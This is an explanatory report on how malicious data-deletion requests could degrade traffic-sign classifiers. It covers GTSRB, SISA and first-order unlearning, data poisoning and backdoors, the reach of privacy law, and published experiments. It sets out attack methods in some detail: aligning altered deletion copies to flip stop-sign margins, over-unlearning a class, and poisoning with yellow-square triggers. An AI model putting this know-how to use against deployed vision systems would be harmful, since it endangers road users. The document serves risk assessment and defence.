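# Malicious data-deletion requests as a risk to traffic-sign recognition and other safety-critical vision systems

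## What traffic-sign classifiers, deletion requests and machine unlearning are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The demand comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act both let people ask a company to erase their personal data, but erasing an image file does not change a model already trained on it. A deletion request is a request to remove specific data from a dataset and, where required, from the models trained on it. Unlearning changes the model, so whoever chooses the data to delete has some influence over how the model behaves afterwards.

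Malicious unlearning is the use of data-deletion requests to make a model fail in a way the requester wants after it is updated to remove the data. Qian, Zhao and colleagues gave a road-safety example in the introduction to *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning*, presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2023. An attacker, they wrote, could send malicious requests to the owner of a traffic-sign classifier and "cause the unlearned model to misclassify the Stop sign". None of their experiments used traffic signs. They worked with general image collections, and a typical goal was to make the updated model label a bird as a dog, so the stop-sign case is a conjecture by analogy.

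### How a classifier turns a picture into a sign type

A traffic-sign classifier takes a small picture of one sign and outputs the sign's type. The vehicle's software first has to find the sign in the full camera frame (detection), and may also follow it from frame to frame (tracking).

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the committee of neural networks that scored best in a 2011 competition. Each network takes an image scaled to 48 by 48 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 6,912 numbers. Layers of units combine those numbers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. The last layer has 43 units, one for each type of sign in the competition. Their outputs are the class scores, and the classifier's answer is the type with the highest score. For example, a picture that scores 0.90 for "stop"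 and 0.06 for "no entry" is classified as a stop sign.

The classifier learns what a stop sign looks like from labelled examples instead of following a written description. The weights in those sums start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The training program takes an example, computes the scores, and compares them with the correct label using a loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the label. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over the whole training set many times. Every step starts from weights that all the earlier examples have shaped, so an engineer cannot simply subtract one example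 later.

Every possible 48-by-48 picture can be treated as a point in a very large space. The trained classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each sign type. The decision boundary between "stop" and "speed limit 80" is the set of pictures for which those two scores tie. Training examples help determine where the boundary lies. For instance, a faded stop sign labelled "stop" pulls similar pictures into the stop region. Removing or altering such examples may move the boundary far enough to put some real stop signs on the wrong side. Most such shifts are harmless, so an attacker has to cause one in a particular place.

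### The German benchmark and its stop signs

Many researchers test sign classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, then discarded the rarest sign types and the shortest image sequences. From the car's approach to each remaining sign, they kept 30 evenly spaced images. That left 51,840 images of a little over 1,700 signs in 43 classes. Each image shows a single sign with a narrow margin around it, and each physical sign appears in only one sequence, according to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset*, the benchmark's official description.

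The test set has 12,630 images. *Improved Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Algorithm for Intelligent Vehicles* gives 39,209 for the training set, so the total is one image less than the original figure. All 30 images of a physical sign are in the same set, so a network is never tested on a physical sign it trained on.

The number of test images showing stop signs is harder to establish, because Stallkamp and colleagues published the class frequencies only as a chart. *RoadSignsClassification* (tronik27, 2021), a public code repository, includes a class-by-class test report that lists 270. The report's total is 12,608, which is 22 too few. But each sign has 30 images, so every class count should be a multiple of 30, and rounding each of the 43 listed counts up to a multiple of 30 gives exactly the correct total of 12,630. The stop count is already a multiple of 30, so 270 is very probably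 right, which would mean nine physical stop signs. The training set is about three times as large and was split to keep the same class proportions, so it should hold roughly 800 stop images from fewer than thirty signs.

Nine signs are too few to show much about how well a classifier recognizes stop signs behind branches, under snow or at night. The 270 stop-sign images are also only 2.1% of the test set, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still have 97.9% accuracy.

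Overall scores on GTSRB are close to the maximum. The winning committee of 2011 reached 99.46%, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best one. The top entry on the official leaderboard (Institut für Neuroinformatik, *Results*) scores 99.71%. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which introduces a synthetic collection of 211 German sign types, treats GTSRB as saturated. A good GTSRB result shows that a classifier can classify clean, cropped images of common German signs, but the benchmark doesn't test detection.

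### What it means for a model to unlearn

If someone whose data was used to train such a classifier asks for deletion, erasing their stored images doesn't change the model's weights. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call erasure alone "relatively meaningless" for deep learning, because the model still holds patterns it learned from the images.

An unlearning method is judged against the model the company would have had without the deleted data. The full training set D consists of the records to delete, D_u, and the records that remain, D_r. Training on D gives the original model, and training from scratch on D_r gives the retrained model. An unlearning method starts from the original model and must produce one that nobody can tell apart from the retrained model.

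Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning in terms of distributions. If a company trained on D and unlearned D_u many times, the resulting models should have the same distribution as models trained on D_r many times.

This definition does not guarantee accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that even full retraining can produce a worse model if the deleted share is too large or the deleted examples were especially typical of their class. A deletion can therefore satisfy the definition and still leave a classifier worse at recognizing stop signs. The formal setting in their paper also assumes an honest service provider, who must convince the user that the data are gone, but sets no similar condition on the user's motives. This is reasonable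 for a privacy definition, but it leaves the attack that Qian and colleagues describe outside the definition's scope.

### Retraining, SISA and approximate updates

Exact unlearning removes data by retraining all or part of the model without it. The simplest version is full retraining, which deletes the records from the training set and trains a new model from scratch. This method is easy to understand, and it guarantees that the new model has not been trained on the deleted records. Its drawback is that each request or batch of requests requires repeating the full training computation.

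Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The operator divides the training set into shards and trains one sub-model on each in isolation. Each shard is further divided into slices. The sub-model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the operator saves its weights before adding each new slice. The system classifies a picture by majority vote of the sub-models. When a deletion request arrives, the operator finds the shard and slice that hold the record, restores the weights saved just before that slice was added, and retrains only that sub-model from there, without the record.

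Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each in their main experiments. The same layout on GTSRB would give each sub-model about 1,960 images, some 40 of them stop signs. If the operator assigned images to shards at random, the 30 images of a single physical sign, called a track, would be spread across about 16 shards, and a request to delete that sign would require about 16 partial retrainings. Keeping each track in one shard would reduce this to one. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the method to remove an entire class from an image classifier.

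Approximate unlearning skips the retraining. It adjusts the existing model's parameters (its weights) to estimate what retraining would have produced. One widely used form comes from Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. They wanted to correct records as well as delete them, for example to overwrite a credit-card number that had slipped into the training text. Their starting point is that replacing a record amounts to adding the loss on the corrected version to the training objective and taking away the loss on the original. Solving the new objective in full would cost as much as retraining, so they take a single step towards the solution. This is the first-order update:

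new parameters = old parameters − τ × (sum of loss gradients on the corrected records − sum of loss gradients on the original records)

In symbols, θ_u = θ* − τ × ( Σ ∇ℓ(z̃; θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z; θ*) ), where

- θ* is the full list of the model's parameters before the update, and θ_u the list after it;
- z is an original record, meaning an image and its label as they stood in the training set, and z̃ is the corrected version of that record;
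- ℓ is the loss, the same measure of error that training used;
- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, one number for each parameter, computed here at the old parameters;
- Σ adds up the gradients over all the records in the request;
- τ (tau) is the unlearning rate, a small positive constant that the operator has to choose.

For example, a parameter might have the value 0.500, with τ set to 0.01. If its gradients add up to 3 on the corrected records and to 1 on the originals, its new value is 0.500 − 0.01 × (3 − 1) = 0.480. The same calculation updates every other parameter in the network, typically millions of them.

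The first term inside the brackets lowers the loss on the corrected records, as an ordinary training step would. Subtracting the second term raises the loss on the original records, which weakens what the model learned from them. If the corrected and original records are identical, the two terms cancel and the parameters don't change. If there are no corrected records, the first term is zero and the formula becomes a plain deletion, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on the deleted data.

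The formula uses the corrected records unchanged, so a requester who supplies them helps to set the direction in which every parameter moves. Qian and colleagues' attack exploits this. The attacker asks the operator to remove small "modifications" from training images, on the pretext of noise or privacy, having computed them in advance to produce a chosen error.

Warnecke and colleagues also give a second-order update, which replaces τ with the inverse Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, and so removes the need to choose a rate. They prove that their updates come close to retraining for models whose loss has a single lowest point. Deep neural networks, including the sign classifiers above, do not meet that condition, so the evidence for them is experimental.

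### Poisoned data, backdoors and altered signs

Malicious unlearning is related to an older attack, data poisoning, in which someone places harmful examples in a training set. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on chosen inputs. One form of targeted poisoning creates a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger.

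Suppose a contributor adds a few hundred photographs of stop signs to a training set. Each sign has a small yellow square stuck below the lettering, and each photograph is labeled "speed limit 80". This is data poisoning. A network trained on the set may learn to classify ordinary stop signs correctly but output "speed limit 80" whenever the yellow square is present. That fault is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger.

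Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 12,500 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images right, its clean accuracy is 99.0%. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. If the tester pastes the yellow square onto the 270 stop images and the model classifies 243 of them as "speed limit 80", the attack success rate is 90%. The same model can have both figures, so a team that measures only clean accuracy would approve it.

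An attack through deletion requests does not need a trigger. In Qian and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot alter the target pictures and instead aims to make the updated model misclassify them. The attack success rate is the share of these pictures that the model misclassifies as intended. An attacker can also combine poisoning with deletion, since the person who contributed the data is often entitled to ask for its removal.

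Tampering with the sign itself is a different and better-known way to fool a sign classifier. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers put a camouflage-art pattern on a stop sign and photographed it from a range of distances and angles. A network with 95.7% accuracy on its test set classified the sign as "speed limit 80" in 80% of the stationary tests, and the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time in a drive-by test. The result depended on the viewpoint, and from ten feet away and 15 degrees off centre the network still classified the sign as "stop".

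That experiment left the network's parameters unchanged. The fault was on the sign itself, where a road worker could see and remove it, and it affected only vehicles that passed that sign. A changed model affects every vehicle that installs the update, while the signs along the road look normal. A backdoor requires corrupting the model beforehand and also putting the yellow square on the sign.

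## Find out who can change the model by asking for deletion

Someone outside the company can change a traffic-sign classifier through deletion requests only if four conditions hold together. An engineer can check each one against a record:

1. The requester's data entered the model's training set. The training manifest, a list of every training image and its origin, settles this.
2. The company accepts the request. The log of requests and replies shows its decision.
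3. The deployed model changes because of the request. The version history should link each new set of weights to the data that engineers removed beforehand.
4. The changed model reaches vehicles. The release log shows which cars installed it.

If a record is missing, it is safest to assume that the condition holds. A requester may also be able to fake the first condition by submitting altered copies of images, if the operator doesn't compare them with the originals.

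Liu and colleagues separate three roles in an unlearning system: contributing data, requesting deletion and using the model. An attacker with more of these roles is generally stronger. A car owner who shares video with the manufacturer can have all three.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes such an attacker. The attacker controls one or more user accounts and can create fake ones. Through these accounts, the attacker contributes data with changes small enough to get past an occasional manual audit, then asks for it to be erased. The aim is to waste the company's computing time, not to cause misreadings. The unlearning method under attack makes a quick approximate update for each deletion and keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a set limit, the company has to retrain from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as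 long as one update. Deleting the crafted records raises the bound faster than deleting ordinary ones. The method handles only linear models, which are much simpler than the networks in a sign classifier.

Marchant and colleagues assume that a company erases the files and also removes the data's influence from its models. Whether a carmaker must do both depends on the law and on what its images contain.

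### What the law requires a company to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand the erasure of their personal data on six grounds. Four of them matter most for driving data:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue.
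- The company processed the data unlawfully.

The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. Product safety is not on the list. A carmaker could argue that road safety overrides an objection, but it can't use that argument to refuse a customer who withdraws consent unless it has another legal basis for keeping the video.

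A company may be able to satisfy an erasure request without deleting the whole image. In October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave a non-binding opinion in the case of a man who wanted the Diocese of Ghent to erase his details from its baptismal register. According to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, Medina thought that if the man wins, the Church must obscure the identifying details but could keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer made him identifiable. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could blur a pedestrian's face and keep the stop sign behind them. The carmaker would produce the corrected image itself, so the requester would not control its pixels.

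California's deletion right covers personal information that a business collected from the consumer. A business that accepts a request must also tell its service providers to delete the information. It must tell third parties that bought the information to do the same, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Exceptions include information needed for security, for repairing errors in existing functions, and for meeting legal duties. Since January 2025, the state's definition has explicitly covered personal information in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A classifier that outputs only sign types and scores doesn't easily fit that description.

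### Whether a picture of a sign is personal data

The GDPR applies only to information about an identified or identifiable person. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published a draft test for this in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Information meets the test if it relates to a person and someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose of its use, or its effect on them.

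A tightly cropped picture of a stop sign, with nothing else attached, meets none of those three criteria. It shows a public object, the company uses it to teach a network what stop signs look like, and nobody gets different treatment as a result. It is very probably not personal data. What the company stores with the picture can change the answer:

- A recognizable face in the background is information about a person by its content.
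- A number plate points to a vehicle's registered keeper. The company may need an official register to find the name, but the EDPB counts any extra information that the law gives a company a means to obtain.
- Location and time show where the car was, and so probably where its driver was. The EDPB gives the example of taxi locations that a company collects to plan routes but that also show when drivers take breaks.
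- A vehicle or account number links the image to a customer.

Whether a file is personal data can also depend on who holds it. A carmaker that can match a crop to a customer's journey holds personal data, while an independent research group that receives only the crop may not. The crop is still personal data for a labelling contractor working on the carmaker's instructions, because the EDPB judges the contractor's data from the carmaker's position. A dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data all counts as personal data unless the company handles the two parts separately.

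Carmakers' own notices define personal data more broadly. Volkswagen's *Privacy Policy for the Research, Development, Testing, And Validation*, which covers test drives run jointly with the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, lists text on shops and street signs among the personal data collected, along with number plates and video of people. This is a sensible precaution for a full recording, since a street name can reveal a location, but it doesn't make an image cropped to just a stop sign personal data.

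A carmaker could therefore largely shield its sign classifier from privacy requests by training on bare crops and discarding the link to the source vehicle. But if an account turns out to have contributed poisoned images, investigators need that link to find the account's other images. Keeping a coded source number in a separate, restricted file preserves the link, though the crops may then count as personal data for the company holding that file.

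### When the duty reaches the trained model

Even if an image is personal data, the weights trained on it may not be. In its earlier *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB told regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that somebody obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

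A classifier trained on bare sign crops should pass. It has no output for a name, a face or a place, and its training images contained little personal data for it to retain. The company would still need evidence, because the EDPB mentions membership inference, or working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training set. A detector trained on whole street scenes that show pedestrians and number plates would be harder to defend.

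If a regulator finds that a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, it can issue a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The regulator must keep the measure proportionate, and may consider the risk to people, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would fix the problem.

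The EDPB also suggests voluntary measures. A company can honour erasure requests that fall outside Article 17, or try unlearning techniques when people report personal data that a model has memorized. Either measure lets more people influence the model than the law requires. The EDPB also suggests a waiting period between collecting data and training on them, which can reduce deletion requests against the trained model because people can withdraw their data before any model has learned from them.

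Marchant and colleagues cite a 2021 action by the US Federal Trade Commission as evidence that erasure rights extend to trained models. The commission accused the photo app Everalbum of deceiving its users and made it delete face-recognition models. Because the commission was enforcing consumer-protection law, the case is better evidence of what a regulator can order than of what one person can achieve by requesting deletion.

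But a deletion can change a deployed model even when no law requires the model to be changed. Suppose a carmaker erases a customer's clips in March and trains its next model from scratch in June on the remaining data. An attacker who wanted those genuine images kept out of training has succeeded, although nobody ran an unlearning method.

An attacker who relies on altered copies also needs the company to feed those copies into an update formula like Warnecke and colleagues'. Ordinary retraining never does this, so Qian and colleagues' attack depends on a procedure that the law doesn't clearly require a carmaker to have.

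### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Press reports and *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describe several changes relevant to deletion requests.

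The Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a code replaces the name. Like the EDPB's draft, the article would allow the same file to be personal data for one company but not for another. Critics say this narrows the law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, reports their warning that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR.

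The Council also wants to presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. If a carmaker relied on this interest instead of consent, customers could no longer have their data erased by withdrawing consent. They would have to object to the processing, and the carmaker could argue that road safety overrides the objection.

Another change would let companies treat requests as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. The change might stop a flood of requests from one account, but the company would have little evidence of abuse if an attacker sent one plausible request from each of fifty accounts.

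An earlier compromise text went further on models, though only for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a rule for cases where erasure is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. The company would have to protect the data against further use instead.

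None of this is law yet. In late November 2026 negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament's position, and EU leaders aim to finish by the end of 2027. Until any of it becomes law, an assessor has to apply the GDPR as it stands.

### Images from customers' cars

Manufacturers openly describe using customers' recordings to improve the software in cars. BMW Group says video from customer vehicles is indispensable for training safety systems because it captures rare situations that test fleets cannot reproduce. It lists Speed Limit Info, which shows drivers the current limit, among the systems this data can improve. Škoda's *Learning from data* describes a similar programme across the Volkswagen Group, which is scheduled to start rolling out in January 2026 and will deliver improvements to customers through software updates. A customer's images could therefore realistically be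 used to train a model that is then installed in cars on the road.

Customers have much less control over which images the company receives. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* lists emergency braking, full manual braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres among the events that can trigger a transmission. The car does not transmit continuously, and the customer must consent first. Someone who wanted to fill the dataset with images of particular stop signs might have to brake hard in front of each one, and the company would still decide which clips to label.

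Getting a deletion request accepted can be harder still. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, cars process images of street signs on board by default, and owners must opt in before the company receives recordings for fleet learning, its term for training on customers' data. Tesla also says it does not link those recordings to the owner's account, except after a safety-critical event. Electrek reported an older Tesla statement that nobody could search the company's system for clips from a specific car. If that is still true, Tesla cannot find most of the clips an owner might want deleted, so the request fails before it affects a model.

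BMW Group, by contrast, says it always pseudonymises product-development data so that nobody can trace them back to the customer. But the data remain personal if anyone at BMW still has the key that matches the pseudonyms to customers.

Passers-by are in the weakest position to change the model. A person who thinks that one of BMW's Parking Test Cars filmed them has to supply the place, date, time and where they were relative to the car. BMW Group warns that even these details may not be enough to verify their entitlement, because the company does not identify the people in its recordings. Someone who notices the car can ask the test driver on the spot to delete the recording, but this removes the images before they reach a training set.

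These statements all concern recordings and don't describe retraining or adjusting a model after a deletion request, so an assessor has to get that information from the company's engineers.

### Crowdsourced street images

Volunteers upload street-level photographs to platforms such as Mapillary. An attacker has far more control over these photographs than over images from a customer's car. A contributor chooses which signs to photograph, can edit the files before uploading them, and may be able to open several accounts. If the platform lets contributors remove their own uploads, an attacker needs no legal ground for deletion, whether or not the images are personal data.

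Deleting a photograph from the platform may not affect the vehicle, because a carmaker that copied the collection in January still has its copy when a contributor deletes the photograph in March. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That duty doesn't cover pictures without personal data, which should include most sign photographs once the platform has blurred faces and number plates.

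A carmaker that downloads the collection afresh before each training run imports every deletion automatically, without receiving a request that anyone could review. An assessor should find out whether the training scripts use a fixed snapshot or the live collection. With a snapshot, engineers can compare the old and new versions to see which images are missing. If most are stop signs from a handful of accounts, someone should investigate before training starts.

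### Datasets and models from suppliers

When a carmaker buys images or a finished classifier, the deletion request may go to another company. Companies can also share responsibility for the data. Volkswagen names itself and two companies then in the Continental group, a major supplier of driver-assistance systems, as joint controllers of data from certain test vehicles. Under the GDPR, a person can exercise their rights against any joint controller, so the company that receives the request may not be the one that trains the model.

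The EDPB's 2024 opinion covers the case in which one company develops a model unlawfully and another deploys it. Depending on the circumstances, the developer may have to notify the deployer when it erases data. The deployer should also make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. Neither duty guarantees that a carmaker deploying the model learns which images of which signs were deleted, and it may only receive a new version of the dataset.

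A purchase contract can close this gap. It should require the supplier to report every deletion that affects a delivered dataset or model, with a count for each sign type and the method of removal. The carmaker can then decide how much to test the update before releasing it. Vehicle approval rules may require some testing anyway.

### Outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers

Qian et al. and Marchant et al. tested their attacks in experiments, not on a carmaker's system. None of the company statements above mentions a deletion request that changed a deployed driving model, or an attack of this kind. That is weak evidence about whether such an attack has happened, since a company would have little reason to announce it and the result would look like any other software update.

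An outsider also needs information. Marchant and colleagues test an attacker who can see the other users' training data and the model's current state, though they concede that this may be too pessimistic. They also test an attacker who knows only the model's architecture and must use similar data from elsewhere. An outsider attacking a carmaker's model would usually be closer to the second case, or know even less, because the architecture may also be secret.

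Employees already have much of this information and don't have to meet some of the conditions. A clerk who processes deletion requests could invent one, or attach the wrong image numbers to a real one. An engineer who can edit the training set or the weights doesn't need a request. Someone who breaks into a supplier's systems could poison a dataset or tamper with a finished model, which the supplier would then deliver as usual. These routes are easier than persuading a carmaker to find, accept and act on a stranger's request.

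An insider can still use a deletion request as cover for removing particular images. The privacy rules that justify the removal also discourage the company from keeping copies that an investigator could examine later. The manifest should therefore record who authorized each removal, the sign type and the number of images, which the company can do without keeping the images.

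## Assess requests that misstate the data to be deleted

A deletion request can identify an image by its number in the company's records, in which case the company retrieves its own stored file, or it can include a copy of the image. If the company feeds that copy into the update, the requester decides which pixels the unlearning program processes. A request is mismatched if its data differ from the data in the training set. The submitted image may be a training image with a few faint changes, or it may never have been in the training set.

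Some companies must work from the copies that users submit. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloud provider that runs a model for its developer but does not hold the training set, so it cannot compare the images a user uploads for deletion with the originals. A carmaker that trains its own sign classifier normally has the training images, but a contractor that only maintains the finished model may not.

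### Why the submitted copy matters

In Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update, the submitted copy supplies one of the two gradients that move the parameters. Its effect on a particular stop sign depends on the sign's margin, m, which is the score for "stop" minus the highest score for any other sign type. The classifier gets the sign right as long as m is above zero. For a small update, a standard approximation gives:

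change in m ≈ −τ × Σ ∇m · ( ∇ℓ(z̃) − ∇ℓ(z) )

Here ∇m lists how fast the margin would change with each parameter, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. As in the update formula, z is an original record, z̃ the submitted copy, ℓ the loss and τ the unlearning rate. The sum has one term for each record in the request, and each term raises or lowers the margin slightly. The pixels of the copy affect the direction and size of that change. A requester who knows the model's parameters can calculate the change before sending the request.

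Other methods use gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the submitted images. Deleting an image this way changes little if the model already classifies it correctly with near certainty, because its gradient is close to zero. An altered or unfamiliar image can move the parameters much further if the model gets it wrong, because its gradient is then large.

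### An example with 200 altered records

Suppose a classifier scores a stop sign 0.62 for "stop" and 0.32 for "speed limit 80", a margin of 0.30. A requester submits altered copies of 200 training images, and each copy shifts the margin by 0.002, or less than 1%.

If the shifts go in random directions, they largely cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of records, so it is 0.002 × √200, or about 0.028. The margin stays near 0.30, so the classifier still answers "stop". If all 200 shifts point the same way, they total 0.40. The margin falls to −0.10, so the classifier answers "speed limit 80".

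151 perfectly aligned records would be enough to change the answer, whereas it would take about 22,500 records with random directions, more than half of the GTSRB training set, for the typical total to reach 0.30. Imperfect alignment can also be enough. The answer still changes if 176 of the 200 records push the wrong way and the other 24 push the opposite way.

These numbers are invented, and real shifts don't add up so neatly, because a large update changes the gradients. But the example shows why an experiment needs a control group of random changes. If random changes of the same size do no damage, the damage must come from the alignment and not merely from updating the model on altered images.

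### Making a classifier read birds as dogs

Qian and colleagues ran that comparison on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They trained a network, chose some test images of birds, and tried to make the updated network label them as dogs. The attacker could alter a random 2% to 10% of the training images, changing each pixel by only a few brightness levels out of 255. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the network's structure and parameters. The control requests contained random noise instead of calculated changes.

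With 6% of the training images altered, the attack success rate depended on the unlearning method:

- The first-order update gave about 76%.
- Unrolling SGD, which adds back gradients of the deleted data computed at the network's starting weights, gave 79%.
- Amnesiac unlearning, which keeps a log of the parameter changes from each batch of training data so that the operator can reverse them, gave 87%.

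Random noise had almost no effect with the first two methods, but it reached 36.5% with amnesiac unlearning when the requests covered 10% of the images. Part of that method's 87% may therefore come from general disruption.

The experiment is good evidence that calculated changes can steer an update, but weaker evidence about what one car owner could do, because 6% of CIFAR-10 is 3,000 images. The same share would be about 2,350 images in GTSRB, or all the images of about 78 physical signs, and 60,000 for a carmaker with a million training images. An attacker would need many accounts or access to a supplier's dataset.

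Hiding the model's parameters doesn't reliably stop the attack. Qian and colleagues also prepared altered images on a substitute network and used them against a network with a different architecture. With 8% of the images altered, the success rate ranged from 43% to 93%, depending on the pair of networks. But both networks in each pair learned from the same public dataset, and an outsider wouldn't have a carmaker's training images.

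A task with more classes seems to be harder to attack. On 50 classes from the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the first-order attack succeeded 56% of the time with 6% of the images altered, even though Qian and colleagues allowed pixel changes twice as large. The network was also different, so the number of classes may not fully explain the result. GTSRB has 43 classes, and classifiers trained on it are far more accurate than most of the models in these experiments. A more accurate classifier probably has larger margins for an attack to overcome, but nobody has measured this for deletion requests on signs.

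### Why retraining did not help

Qian and colleagues also attacked SISA, the exact unlearning method that retrains sub-models on separate shards. They divided 20,000 CIFAR-10 images into five shards and altered images in three, the minimum needed to control a majority vote. The attack succeeded 52.5% of the time with 4% of the images altered, 75% with 6%, and 97.5% with 10%. Their error ranges fit 40 attempts per success rate, so 75% would mean 30 successes.

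Retraining removes a record's influence completely only if the record leaves the training set. In these requests, the attacker asked the operator to correct images, not delete them. The operator replaced each original with the attacker's altered copy, kept the label, and retrained the sub-model. The sub-models therefore learned directly from the altered images, as they would in ordinary data poisoning.

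If the operator had deleted the same images outright, the altered pixels would never have reached the sub-models. To get the same protection when correcting an image, a carmaker can delete its own stored original and treat the replacement as a new contribution that must pass the usual checks before training. The carmaker usually doesn't need the replacement, because losing one photograph of a stop sign has very little effect on the classifier.

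The attack on SISA also reduced accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The attacked group of sub-models classified about 62% of them correctly, compared with about 73% when Qian and colleagues' defence removed suspect records. An engineer who compared the model before and after the update would probably have noticed a loss of that size.

### Tampering with a stream of other people's requests

A company that receives deletion requests every week may update its model many times a year. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), studied an attacker who exploits these repeated updates. The attacker owns no training data but interferes with other users' requests. When a user asks to delete an image, the attacker can turn the request into one to modify the image and attach a slightly altered copy. The attacker must decide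 immediately whether to interfere, and tries to do so rarely to avoid suspicion.

Zhao and colleagues ran sequences of 300 requests on synthetic data, census records, and handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacker targeted a particular faulty model, and the updates moved the real model's parameters steadily closer to it, while random interference did not. The attacker could also skip many of the requests and still get nearly as close.

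Closeness in parameters is an indirect measure, though, because two models with similar parameters can still disagree about a picture near a decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many pictures the sequentially attacked models misread. The attacker must also know the current model and be able to edit requests between the customer and the training system, which in a car company suggests an employee or an intruder. A checksum attached to each request when the customer submits it would reveal the edit.

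Malicious requests normally arrive mixed with ordinary ones. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) notes that ordinary deletions might weaken the model further, or might stabilize it and thwart the attack. In the margin example, suppose 2,000 ordinary deletions accompany the 200 aligned records, and each ordinary deletion shifts the margin by 0.002 in a random direction. Their combined shift is typically about 0.09, but keeping the stop sign correctly classified takes a shift of at least 0.10 in the right direction. That would happen roughly one time in eight, so a company can't count on ordinary deletions to counteract an attack.

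### Wiping out one class

Hu and colleagues gave their attacker much less information than Qian and colleagues did. The attacker could only send pictures to the model and read the class probabilities it returned. The attacker owned some of the airplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 training data and asked the provider to delete them, but submitted copies with faint changes that brought them close to a decision boundary or just across it. Hu and colleagues call the result over-unlearning, because the model loses more than it would if the attacker had submitted the original pictures.

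The provider used the first-order update and overwrote the submitted pictures with random noise. The requests covered either 10% or 50% of the airplane training pictures:

| Pictures submitted for deletion | Accuracy on airplanes | Accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| 400 true copies | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| 400 altered copies | about 29.5% | about 73.5% |
| 2,000 true copies | 70.8% | 78.7% |
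| 2,000 altered copies | about 2% | about 66.5% |

The 400 altered copies are 1% of the training set, a much smaller share than Qian and colleagues used. In GTSRB, 10% of the stop-sign class would be about 80 images, or the images of three physical signs. If stop-sign accuracy fell by the same 52 percentage points, overall accuracy on the GTSRB test set would fall by only 1.1 points.

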